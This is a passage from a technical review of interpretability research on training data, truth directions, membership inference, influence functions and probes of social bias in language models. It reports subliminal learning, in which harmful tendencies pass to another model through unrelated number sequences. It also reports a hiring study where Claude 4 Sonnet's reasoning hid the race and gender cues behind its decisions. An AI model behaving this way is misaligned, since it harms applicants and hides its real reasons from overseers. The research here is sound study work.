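Merullo and colleagues also tried to work backwards, from linearity to word counts. They fitted a regression on one model and used it to estimate how often objects such as "The Beatles" appeared in the other model's training data. OLMo and GPT-J have different training corpora, and the researchers adjusted only for the total number of tokens. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count:

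| What the estimate used | Fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of linearity | 65% | 49% |
| Only the probability and accuracy of the model's answers | 42% | 41% |
| The average count | 31% | 41% |

The first column is encouraging, but the differences in the second column are smaller than the variation between repeated fits. Individual estimates can also be far off. The regression estimated that "Boötes" appeared 974,550 times, when the true count was 2,817. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

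The transfer between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both corpora are large collections of mostly English text, and a name that is common in one is probably common in the other. The regression might be estimating how famous something is in general. A harder test would use names that are common in one corpus and rare in the other.

None of this establishes that frequency *causes* linearity. Countries and their languages probably appear in more varied contexts than stars and constellations do, and alongside more related facts, and either difference could help a linear map form. In the checkpoints, frequent relations became linear early, which counts against the idea that linearity simply comes with longer training. To test the effect of frequency, researchers could add a few thousand sentences about constellations to the corpus, train again and see whether causality rises.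 Claims that a model's biases come from its English web text, such as Tang and colleagues' account of Mistral's preferences, need the same kind of test.

### Where a truth direction might come from

Frequency in the training data may help explain why a model links Paris with France in a simple way, but not why one direction would separate true from false statements on many subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. So after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model would predict the next sentence better if it represented the text as unreliable.

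They tested this in an artificial world with 512 subjects, each with one correct attribute. Every training example contained two subjects and two attributes, as in "France Paris Churchill British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can predict the second attribute better. With many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

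H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are true and zero when all of them are.

With ρ = 0.99, small one-layer models memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the models became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was false. The truth direction appeared later when ρ was higher, and it didn't appear when every example was true. Because the researchers set ρ and trained several models from different random starting points, these results are evidence that ρ affected whether and when the truth direction appeared.

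Changing ρ changes the number of falsehoods, but the hypothesis is about whether they appear together. Researchers can separate the two by shuffling the second halves across examples, which keeps the number of falsehoods the same but breaks the link between neighbours.

Ravfogel and colleagues got similar results when they trained small transformers on sentences about real facts, one relation at a time. They also found that Llama-3-8B was about 4.5 times less likely to answer a question correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. That fits the hypothesis, though the model may just be continuing a pattern of wrong answers.

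The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label means that, according to the article, the event did not happen, so an accurate report that two meetings were cancelled would count as two falsehoods.

In these experiments, the "true" attribute is also the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. A direction learned this way could therefore represent either what is true or what most sources assert. The tests with implanted facts left the same ambiguity.

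### Was a particular text in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a given text. Most methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, used a probe. To train one, they needed examples that the model had and hadn't seen, so they made their own:

1. Collect texts published after the model's release, or have ChatGPT write similar ones.
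2. Choose half of them at random and fine-tune a copy of the model on those.
3. Train a linear probe on the copy's activations to tell the two halves apart.
4. Run the text in question through the original model and apply the probe.

On the WikiMIA benchmark, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.68 for OPT-6.7B, while the other methods reached at most 0.66. On abstracts of scientific papers, the probe's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.60.

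*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced WikiMIA, which counts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as seen and pages about events after 2022 as unseen. The groups therefore differ in date, and so also in topics and vocabulary. An event from 2015 will probably be more familiar to a model than one from 2023, even if the model was trained on neither page. Liu and colleagues trained their probe on random labels, so it couldn't learn about dates from them, but it could have learned to detect familiarity.

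Another test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on questions from two benchmarks. This time the seen and unseen questions came from the same benchmarks, and the probe's AUROCs were only 0.54 and 0.52. The model had seen each question only once or twice, which might also explain the low scores.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that differences between texts can reveal which ones a model has seen. On eight published datasets, they beat the best reported results without using the model. For WikiMIA, they built a classifier based on how often each word appeared in a text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen texts, it correctly flagged 95% of the seen ones, compared with 43% for the best published attack. For one set of scientific papers, they guessed that the model had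 seen any paper whose citations all dated from before 2022. Even papers from consecutive months differed in their wording. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a term from a conference template.

Some later work includes this check. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of Qwen2-7B on a harder version of WikiMIA. The best AUROC was 0.78, well above that of a classifier using only the text, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. However, the seen and unseen texts still came from different periods, and a model's activations contain much more information about topic and period than word counts do. On two sets of chat data that weren't split by date, the best AUROCs for another model were 0.55 and 0.61.

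*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of data tables, uses a better control. It repeats the test on a model that trained on neither group. If the test still separates the groups, the difference must lie in the data. This control would suit any method that reads a language model's internal state, including those that use neuron activations, as in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025), or attention patterns, as in *AttenMIA* (2026).

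### Why a detector can't prove it

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on someone's data, argue that better detectors won't solve the problem. Suppose an author wants to convince a court that a company trained its model on her book. She needs to show that her test rarely accuses a company wrongly. The relevant false-positive rate is

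Pr(the test flags her book | the model trained without her book)

To estimate this probability, someone would have to train the model many times without the book. The author can't, because she doesn't have the company's data, its training procedure or the money. She can measure how often the test flags other books that the existing model wasn't trained on. But those books differ from hers, and the model may happen to produce unusual results on hers.

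A writer who wants to know whether a model trained on her book might compare the probability it assigns to the book with the probability it assigns to an unpublished version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Publishing a book changes what other people write online, so a fair comparison would need an internet in which the hero was Leo Osborne.

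An author can try to prove that a model was trained on her text in three ways. She can show that the model reproduces a long passage of it, or she can add a statistical watermark or hide a random code in the text before publishing it. If she picks one of 1,000 codes at random and the model ranks hers among the ten most likely, the chance of this happening without training on the code is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This works because she knows how she chose the code and no one else has written about it.

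### Membership in controlled experiments

The argument is about companies that keep their training data secret. With open models, researchers know what the data contained and can sometimes repeat part of the training. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters for comparison. Their attacks worked, but the AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

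*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts from the OLMo 2 models' training data with texts outside it by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier that counted words scored 0.50, the same as guessing, as expected when vocabulary is matched. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, some scores moved by as much as 0.42, which is more than most methods' advantage over guessing.

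Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, went further by rerunning the last 50 billion tokens of training before fine-tuning for OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion parameters. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The Allen Institute's original model served as the comparison, since it was trained on the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents.

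In their main comparison, the model had seen each inserted document once. That raised the document's average log-probability by 0.022 per token relative to its partner, which is about 2% in probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. How well this identified documents depended on what the researchers could compare the model with:

| Comparison model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
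|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 at best | not estimated |
| The model before this stage of training | 0.60 | 87 |
| The same recipe with another random seed | 0.75 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.77 | 13 |

Even with the twin, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and the catch rate for documents inserted eight times was 79%. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

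Even scientific papers that neither model had seen gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that insertion itself added for such papers. Most of the inserted text was scientific papers, so the model had presumably become better at papers in general. This is a real example of the Harry Potter problem. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, in more than 99.9% of trials the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers.

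These experiments used output probabilities, and Banaei and colleagues didn't test methods that use activations. A probe might do better, but it would also have to distinguish a document's own effect from that of similar documents.

### Measuring what a set of documents causes

Knowing that a document was in the training data still doesn't show that it affected a representation. For that, we need to know what the model would have been like without it. Let *S* be a set of documents and let the outcome be a probe's score on some statement. Then

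effect of S = (mean score after training with S) − (mean score after training without S)

Each mean is over several training runs with different random seeds. The seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its data, so two runs can differ even if they use the same documents.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Researchers suspect that a set of encyclopedia pages leads a model to represent "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. They train five models with the pages and five without, and score the statement on a scale where typical false statements get 0 and typical true ones get 1:

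| Training data (invented scores) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the pages | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Without the pages | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The estimated effect is 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.18. If the researchers had trained only one model of each kind, they could have found an effect anywhere from −0.05 to 0.21. The score is 0.67 even without the pages, so they aren't the only reason the models represent the statement as true.

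The result depends on what replaces the encyclopedia pages with information about Canberra. If nothing replaces them, the models trained without them also train for less time. If cooking recipes replace them, the measured effect includes whatever the models learn from encyclopedia pages in general. To isolate the effect of the information about Canberra, the researchers could replace the pages with copies that omit it.

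A probe trained on one training run's model may not work on another's, which affects how researchers can interpret its scores. Suppose one model's activations are (3, 0) for true statements and (0, 0) for false ones, while a second model's are (0, 3) and (0, 0). The activations separate true from false statements equally well in both models, but a probe with the weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly in the first and gives every statement in the second a score of 0. Nothing in training fixes which entry represents truth, because reordering the entries and changing the model's weights to match leaves its outputs the same.

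Researchers can train a new probe for each model, using statements unrelated to *S*, and then put the scores on a common scale as in the example. Part of any difference may then come from the probes, however. Researchers can also start both runs from the same partly trained model, so that their activations should diverge less. Even then the directions can change, as they did in Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison of Llama before and after fine-tuning.

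### Experiments that change the data

An early example comes from Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who introduced Pythia, a family of models with public data and training code. They repeated the last 7% and, separately, the last 21% of training after changing most of the pronouns to feminine ones. This lowered the models' scores on a gender bias benchmark. The experiment measured the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show how their representations changed. Making the same change from the start of training may also have a different effect.

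Banaei and colleagues' checkpoints suggest that the share of a document's effect that lasts can depend on when the document appears in training. Documents introduced early in the stage the researchers reran had at most 21% of their measured peak effect at the end, compared with 82% for the latest documents. But the early documents had larger effects to begin with, because the model was learning in bigger steps, so the remaining effects were about the same size. Fine-tuning then left 89% of the average effect in place.

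Dai and colleagues used probes to measure the effect of a data change. They fine-tuned a model on randomly chosen mathematics problems and held out others. At each layer, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the next token of the solution, and how well the model's own output step could do so from the same activations. To find the effect of training on a problem, they subtracted the average change for held-out problems:

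effect = (change for trained problems) − (change for held-out problems)

If the probe's measure rises by 0.05 for trained problems and 0.03 for held-out ones (invented numbers), only 0.02 of the rise is specific to the trained problems. Ordinary fine-tuning produced such a difference both in the probe's measure and in the one taken from the model's output step, and more passes through the data made it larger. Reinforcement learning methods designed to reveal a model's training data gave a different result. With one of them, the difference in the output-step measure reached 0.20 at the last layer, while the probe's measure showed no comparable difference. A change in training can therefore affect how a model uses its activations without much affecting what a probe can read from them.

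### Influence functions

Retraining a large model several times to measure the effect of each set of documents usually takes too much compute. Influence functions estimate that effect from a single trained model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced them to modern machine learning in 2017.

Let θ be the model's parameters after training on *n* documents, and let L(z, θ) be its loss on document *z*. We want to know how removing *z* would change some quantity f(θ). The estimate is

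Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest. Training pushed the parameters the opposite way, so removing *z* lets them move back. The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the average loss and describes how strongly the loss on the other documents limits movement in each direction. The gradient ∇f(θ) converts this movement into a change in *f*.

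Suppose training sets a model's only parameter, θ, to the average of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, so that θ = 4. If the loss on each number z is (θ − z)²/2, then *H* is 1 and the gradient for 12 is 4 − 12 = −8. The formula predicts that removing 12 changes θ by −8/5 = −1.6. The true change is −2, because the average of the remaining numbers is 2. In this example, the relative error shrinks as the dataset grows.

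Researchers usually choose *f* to be the model's loss on some answer, but they can use a probe's score instead:

f(θ) = w·h(θ) + b

Here h(θ) is the activation for the statement of interest, and the probe's weights stay fixed. The formula then estimates which documents raised or lowered the score. Because it is based on small changes to one model, it largely avoids the problem of applying the same probe to a model from another training run. But it doesn't correct for flaws in the probe. If the probe partly tracks formal language, some documents may rank among the most influential just because they are formal.

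The estimates have several known sources of error. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. *H* has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues had earlier found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the estimates can be poor predictions of the results of retraining from scratch, even when they closely predict the results of a more limited change that keeps the model near its trained parameters.

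Influence estimates can also understate the effect of redundant documents. Suppose a model's only sources for a fact are two identical documents, either of which would be enough to teach it. Removing one changes almost nothing, so each gets an influence near zero. The sum of their influences is also near zero, although removing both would erase the fact.

Influence scores are most useful for choosing which documents to test. Researchers can remove the highest-scoring documents, retrain the model, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random documents. They can also try removing documents that mention the relevant words, to see whether the influence scores did better than a text search.

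### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a text search can fail completely. They instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a number sequence and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest, which never mentioned owls or any other animal. Asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

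The same thing happened with harmful tendencies. The researchers had a model with such tendencies generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

The trait generally didn't pass between models with different origins, so the numbers probably didn't contain a hidden message that any model could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second further from the first, whatever those outputs are about. The step changes parameters that the models use for many tasks, including answering questions about animals.

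We therefore couldn't learn where this preference came from by counting mentions of owls. We could identify the numbers as the cause by retraining without them, but the same numbers would probably not have this effect on an unrelated model. The effect of a set of documents depends on the model trained on them, so researchers who find an effect in one model need to test for it in another before assuming it holds there.

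## What probes show about a model's attitudes to social groups

Researchers also use probes to study how models represent groups of people, such as nationalities, religions and political movements. A reader could draw four different conclusions from such a study, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model encodes group membership | A probe that predicts the group from activations, with the usual controls |
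| The model associates a group with good or bad words | Association tests and preference probes |
| The model treats people differently | Its decisions about people who differ only in their group |
| The groups themselves differ | Data about the people |

The first three don't always occur together. A model has to represent something about religion to translate a story about a Muslim wedding, but that doesn't mean it approves or disapproves of the religion. A model might also associate a surname with wealth but not use the surname when it scores a job application.

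No probe can support the last claim, because the model learned from what people wrote. Suppose a model associates engineering with men more than with women. This may be because more engineers are men, because writers mention male engineers more often, or because writers repeat a stereotype. The probe's score could be the same in all three cases.

Associations in text sometimes match statistics about people. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), the gender associations of 66 occupations in Google News text accounted for about 46% of the variation in women's share of those jobs. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) reports a less consistent match for associations learned from tweets. The gender associations of political words, for example, tracked gaps in political power between men and women but were only weakly related to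 gaps in health and education. Someone who had only the associations couldn't tell which ones matched the statistics.

### Word-embedding association tests

Most work on the second claim derives from the word-embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. WEAT measures associations between word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. It is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations.

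The test takes two sets of target words, such as European-American and African-American names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word *w*, it compares the average cosine similarity with the two attribute sets:

s(w) = mean cos(w, pleasant words) − mean cos(w, unpleasant words)

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' average *s*, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all the target words. For example, if the averages were 0.06 and 0.02 and the standard deviation were 0.04, the effect size would be 1. To test for significance, researchers repeatedly shuffle the names between the two target sets and check how often a difference at least this large appears.

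Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of known human biases this way, and researchers still use the test. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that job advertisements with "agentic" wording were closer to male words than advertisements with "communal" wording were, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

### A probe for preferences

In a 2023 study, Tang and colleagues tried to improve on WEAT. They wanted to know what a model associates with different groups even when it declines to compare them, and they reported that Mistral "implicitly prefers" Europe to Africa. The thirteen models they studied, including LLaMA 2, CodeLLaMA, Mistral and GPT-J, are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still worth understanding in detail.

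They used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives each item one score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the first item is to win. Here a linear probe θ computes the scores from the two words' activations:

P(word 1 preferred to word 2) = σ(θ·h₁ − θ·h₂)

If the words score 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

The researchers trained separate probes on three harmless sets of words:

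- **Actions:** 50 moral actions, such as helping, and 50 immoral ones, such as stealing.
- **Emotions:** 150 positive and 150 negative emotions.
- **Numbers:** 500 pairs of integers between −1,000 and 1,000, where the larger one counts as more positive.

Each prompt told the model not to be prejudiced and asked which of two words was more positive. For the seven LLaMA 2, CodeLLaMA and Mistral models, the probe learned to predict the model's own answers. The other six models couldn't answer coherently enough, so the researchers supplied the labels themselves.

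Averaged over layers, the probes were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than WEAT on held-out pairs. A probe trained on one set of words and tested on another reached 93% accuracy, compared with 91% for WEAT. This is decent evidence of a shared signal for something like positivity, since a quirk of the emotion words would be unlikely to help with integers.

Tang and colleagues then used the probes to compare groups, namely countries, political ideologies, branches of religions, and careers with "male" or "female" in front, such as "female CEO". For each group, they measured the win rate, which is the share of cross-group pairs in which the probe scores that group's member higher. With two groups, this is the same calculation as AUROC, with group membership as the label.

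Each win rate in the paper averages the three probes at the model's middle layer. The averages over all thirteen models below come from the paper's table of results:

| Group, and what it faced | Average win rate | Models above 50% | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries, against Eastern | 55.7% | 11 of 13 | 59.7% |
| European countries, against African | 55.1% | 10 of 13 | 65.6% |
| Left-wing ideologies, against right-wing | 61.4% | 12 of 13 | 59.6% |
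| Libertarian ideologies, against authoritarian | 62.8% | 13 of 13 | 60.1% |
| Reformist religious branches, against traditional | 57.7% | 12 of 13 | 60.5% |
| Female careers, against male | 54.2% | 10 of 13 | 56.6% |

In the three-way comparison of religions, the average win rates were 53.7% for Christianity, 49.9% for Judaism and 44.6% for Islam.

The paper's text contradicts its table in two places. According to the text, all thirteen models favour Western countries, but in the table CodeLLaMA-34B and GPT-J have win rates of 52.1% and 52.0% for Eastern ones. The text also describes every model except CodeLLaMA-13B as preferring African countries to European ones, but in the table most models lean towards Europe, and CodeLLaMA-13B leans furthest towards Africa. The abstract agrees with the table, so the sentence in the text probably swaps the two continents. If they were swapped back, the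 sentence would still be wrong about two other models that lean slightly towards Africa.

The lists also group countries oddly. They contain 57 Eastern and 138 Western countries, and the total of 195 is about the number of countries in the world. Everywhere outside the Middle East and Far East seems to count as Western, including much of Africa, so a preference for "Western" countries on these lists is not quite what most readers will imagine.

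Tang and colleagues say on their code page that the manuscript is unpublished and that they expect to replace its datasets with ones better grounded in earlier research.

### How surprising is a win rate of 60%?

Tang and colleagues checked whether each win rate differed significantly from 50% with a test that treats every pair as a separate piece of evidence. The two lists give 57 × 138 = 7,866 pairs, and if these were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

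1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 7,866) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

The actual test seems to have used fewer pairs, because 53.1% was significant but 52.3% was not. That would fit a sample of roughly 1,000 pairs and a margin of about 3 points.

The pairs aren't independent, because they reuse the same 195 names. If a probe happens to give Norway a high score, Norway scores higher than nearly all 57 Eastern countries, so those 57 comparisons mostly reflect Norway's one high score.

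The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, allows for this. Suppose each country has a roughly fixed score that has nothing to do with its region, so that every ordering of the 195 countries is equally likely. The win rate is then a rescaled version of a standard statistic, the rank sum. For groups of *m* and *n* countries, its standard deviation is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) = √(196 / 94,392) ≈ 0.046

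The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 9 points. A single probe with no information about regions would often give Western countries a win rate between 41% and 59%. Five of the thirteen models have win rates outside that range, but the paper marks nine as significant.

The true margin could be smaller or larger. Averaging three unrelated probes would reduce it to about 5 points, but these probes are probably related, because they transfer well to each other's words. Similar countries may also receive similar scores. If the countries behaved like clusters of three, with 19 Eastern clusters and 46 Western ones, the standard deviation for one probe would rise to 7.9 points, and none of the thirteen results would stand out.

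The religion results are even less reliable because each religion has only ten branches. The same formula gives a margin of about 22 points for one probe, and all 39 win rates are within that margin of 50%.

Twelve of the thirteen models lean left, which is some evidence that the result isn't a fluke of one model. It is much weaker evidence than thirteen independent studies would provide, because every model received the same list of ideologies, and a quirk in that list would affect all of them. Eight of the thirteen also descend from Meta's LLaMA models.

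### A better null

The shuffled-label control would give a more realistic comparison than either formula. Researchers would flip a coin to decide which word in each training pair counts as preferred, train the three probes on these labels, and record the average win rate for the countries. They would repeat this whole procedure many times.

This works better because it uses the model's real activations. If Norway and Sweden have similar activations, the meaningless probes will tend to give them similar scores. The spread of results therefore reflects the effects of the clustering, the reused names and the averaging of three probes, so nobody has to estimate those effects separately. If a fifth of the meaningless probes gave Western countries at least 59.7%, Mistral's result would be unremarkable.

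Shuffling the countries between regions, as WEAT does, tests only whether two groups differ along a direction. But almost any direction might separate regions whose countries have distinctive activations. Shuffling also treats the countries as interchangeable and so ignores the clustering.

Tang and colleagues consider whether a probe could match the groups by chance. They reply that training a linear probe leads to the same solution whatever its starting point. That rules out random variation between training runs, but the solution could still match geography by chance.

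Even a win rate that beat every shuffled probe would not be enough to show that a model dislikes a country's people. A country with a recent civil war appears in text near words such as "panic" and "fear", including in articles that sympathise with its people. A probe trained on emotions might give that country a low score because the model associates it with bad events. Comparing countries with similar levels of wealth and conflict would help to separate this association from dislike.

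Tang and colleagues also didn't test whether the model uses the signal. A later forum post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, tested this for preferences between tasks. Its probe predicted preferences on new topics (correlation 0.82), and instructions such as "You hate cheese" changed the model's choices and the probe's scores together. Steering along the probe's direction shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17% in borderline cases. The same experiment on groups of people would show whether the signal Tang and colleagues found affects the model's behavior.

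### Does English web text explain the results?

Tang and colleagues suggest that the preferences for Western countries and for Christianity and Judaism come from mostly English training data. Their probes can't test this, and the study includes no model trained mainly on Arabic or Chinese for comparison.

One of their results fits the explanation poorly. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, one of the collections they cite as mostly English, yet it gave Western countries a win rate of only 48.0%. The margins of error are too wide for this to refute the explanation, but English text evidently didn't produce a clear pro-Western lean in this case.

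The comparison between GPT-J and GPT-J-4chan is more informative. The second model is GPT-J after further training on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board.

| Group | GPT-J | GPT-J-4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| European countries | 51.6% | 67.3% |
| Left-wing ideologies | 71.3% | 44.7% |
| Libertarian ideologies | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| Female careers | 57.7% | 46.0% |
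| Christianity | 50.9% | 62.0% |
| Judaism | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Islam | 35.2% | 41.8% |

The drop of 27 points for left-wing ideologies is unlikely to be noise. If the list of 70 ideologies divides evenly between left and right, two unrelated probes would rarely differ by more than about 19 points. Both models had the same pretraining, so the drop is good evidence that fine-tuning can change what these probes find, and that the pretraining text alone does not fully explain their results.

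It is weaker evidence about what in the posts caused the change. The researchers fine-tuned only one model and did not train another on the same amount of ordinary forum text. They also trained a new probe for each model, so part of the change could come from the probes. Islam's win rate rose, which one would not expect from training on a far-right board, though the increase was well within the noise.

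### From associations to decisions

People usually care about these associations because they expect them to affect how a model treats people. Researchers call bias in a model's representations "intrinsic" and bias in its outputs, including decisions, "extrinsic". They have tested for years whether intrinsic bias predicts extrinsic bias.

The best-known early study is by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), whose title, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, is their conclusion. They trained word embeddings and then made them more or less stereotyped, either by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. For each version, they measured bias with WEAT and built a system that used the embeddings.

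One kind of system identified who a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." A biased system might fail to connect "she" with the farmer. Another kind detected hate speech, and the researchers checked whether it missed more abuse aimed at one group than at another.

Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, no relationship held consistently. The clearest positive correlation was for English pronouns with one of the two types of embedding, where one would most expect it because WEAT and the pronoun test both used common career words. For hate speech, many comparisons showed no correlation and some showed a negative one.

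Later work showed that the correlation depends on how well the two measurements match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed the experiment with the same words in both tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal measure correlated strongly with behaviour when computed on one dataset but hardly at all (r² = 0.025) when computed on another. So an internal measure may predict bias on the material it came from but not on other material.

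Studies of newer models disagree too. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews work that found weak correlations after fine-tuning and stronger ones when researchers adapted models with prompts. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compares two models' activations on the same sentences and reports that the difference correlates with behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks it covers.

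*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), a study of Chilean surnames, illustrates the gap between the status a model associates with a name and how it treats people with that name. Eight recent models divided 100 points among possible status levels for a person with a given surname, based on the likely prestige of their university and type of school. Separately, the models scored 192 invented applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changing.

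| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.03 |

The points compare elite surnames with common ones. Elite surnames also scored higher than equally unfamiliar rare surnames in all eight models, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Tang and colleagues' country comparison would benefit from a similar control.

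The correlation between the columns (0.20) is too uncertain to mean much with only eight models. The better evidence is that the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation in five models, including the three with the strongest associations. However, the study measured both columns from the models' outputs, so a probe of their activations might give different results. It also used invented applicants with clear-cut evidence, which may leave less room for stereotypes than real applications do.

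### Equal decisions, different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined the internals of Gemma-3-12B. They gave the model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. It approved about 27% of each group, and the small difference was well within what chance would produce.

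The activations still differed by race, and the average difference grew through most of the network. Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Subtracting the difference had much less effect on applications with Black-associated names. In a Qwen model, these interventions had more effect on applications with Black-associated names than on those with White-associated names, and in a Llama model they gave no reliable result.

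They conclude that a model can pass a test of its decisions and still contain racial information that can change them. That seems right, but the edits were very large. The natural difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so multiplying it by 40 changes the activation by about 40%. The experiment shows that large edits can change decisions, while the equal approval rates show that the natural difference had no detectable effect on average.

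As a control, they repeated the steering with differences between names associated with the same race, and it changed far fewer decisions. But these differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller edit. Scaling both edits to the same length would be a fairer test of whether race explains the effect.

### Editing race and gender in hiring

A model's decisions can look fair in a simple test but become unequal in a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real CVs with names that signalled race and gender, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

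In the simple version, the four open models tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. When the researchers added details such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps rose to as much as 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference.

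The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which changing the signalled race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations. They found a race direction and a gender direction from the difference in average activations between groups, using a separate set of invented scenarios. For a direction *u* of length 1, the edit is

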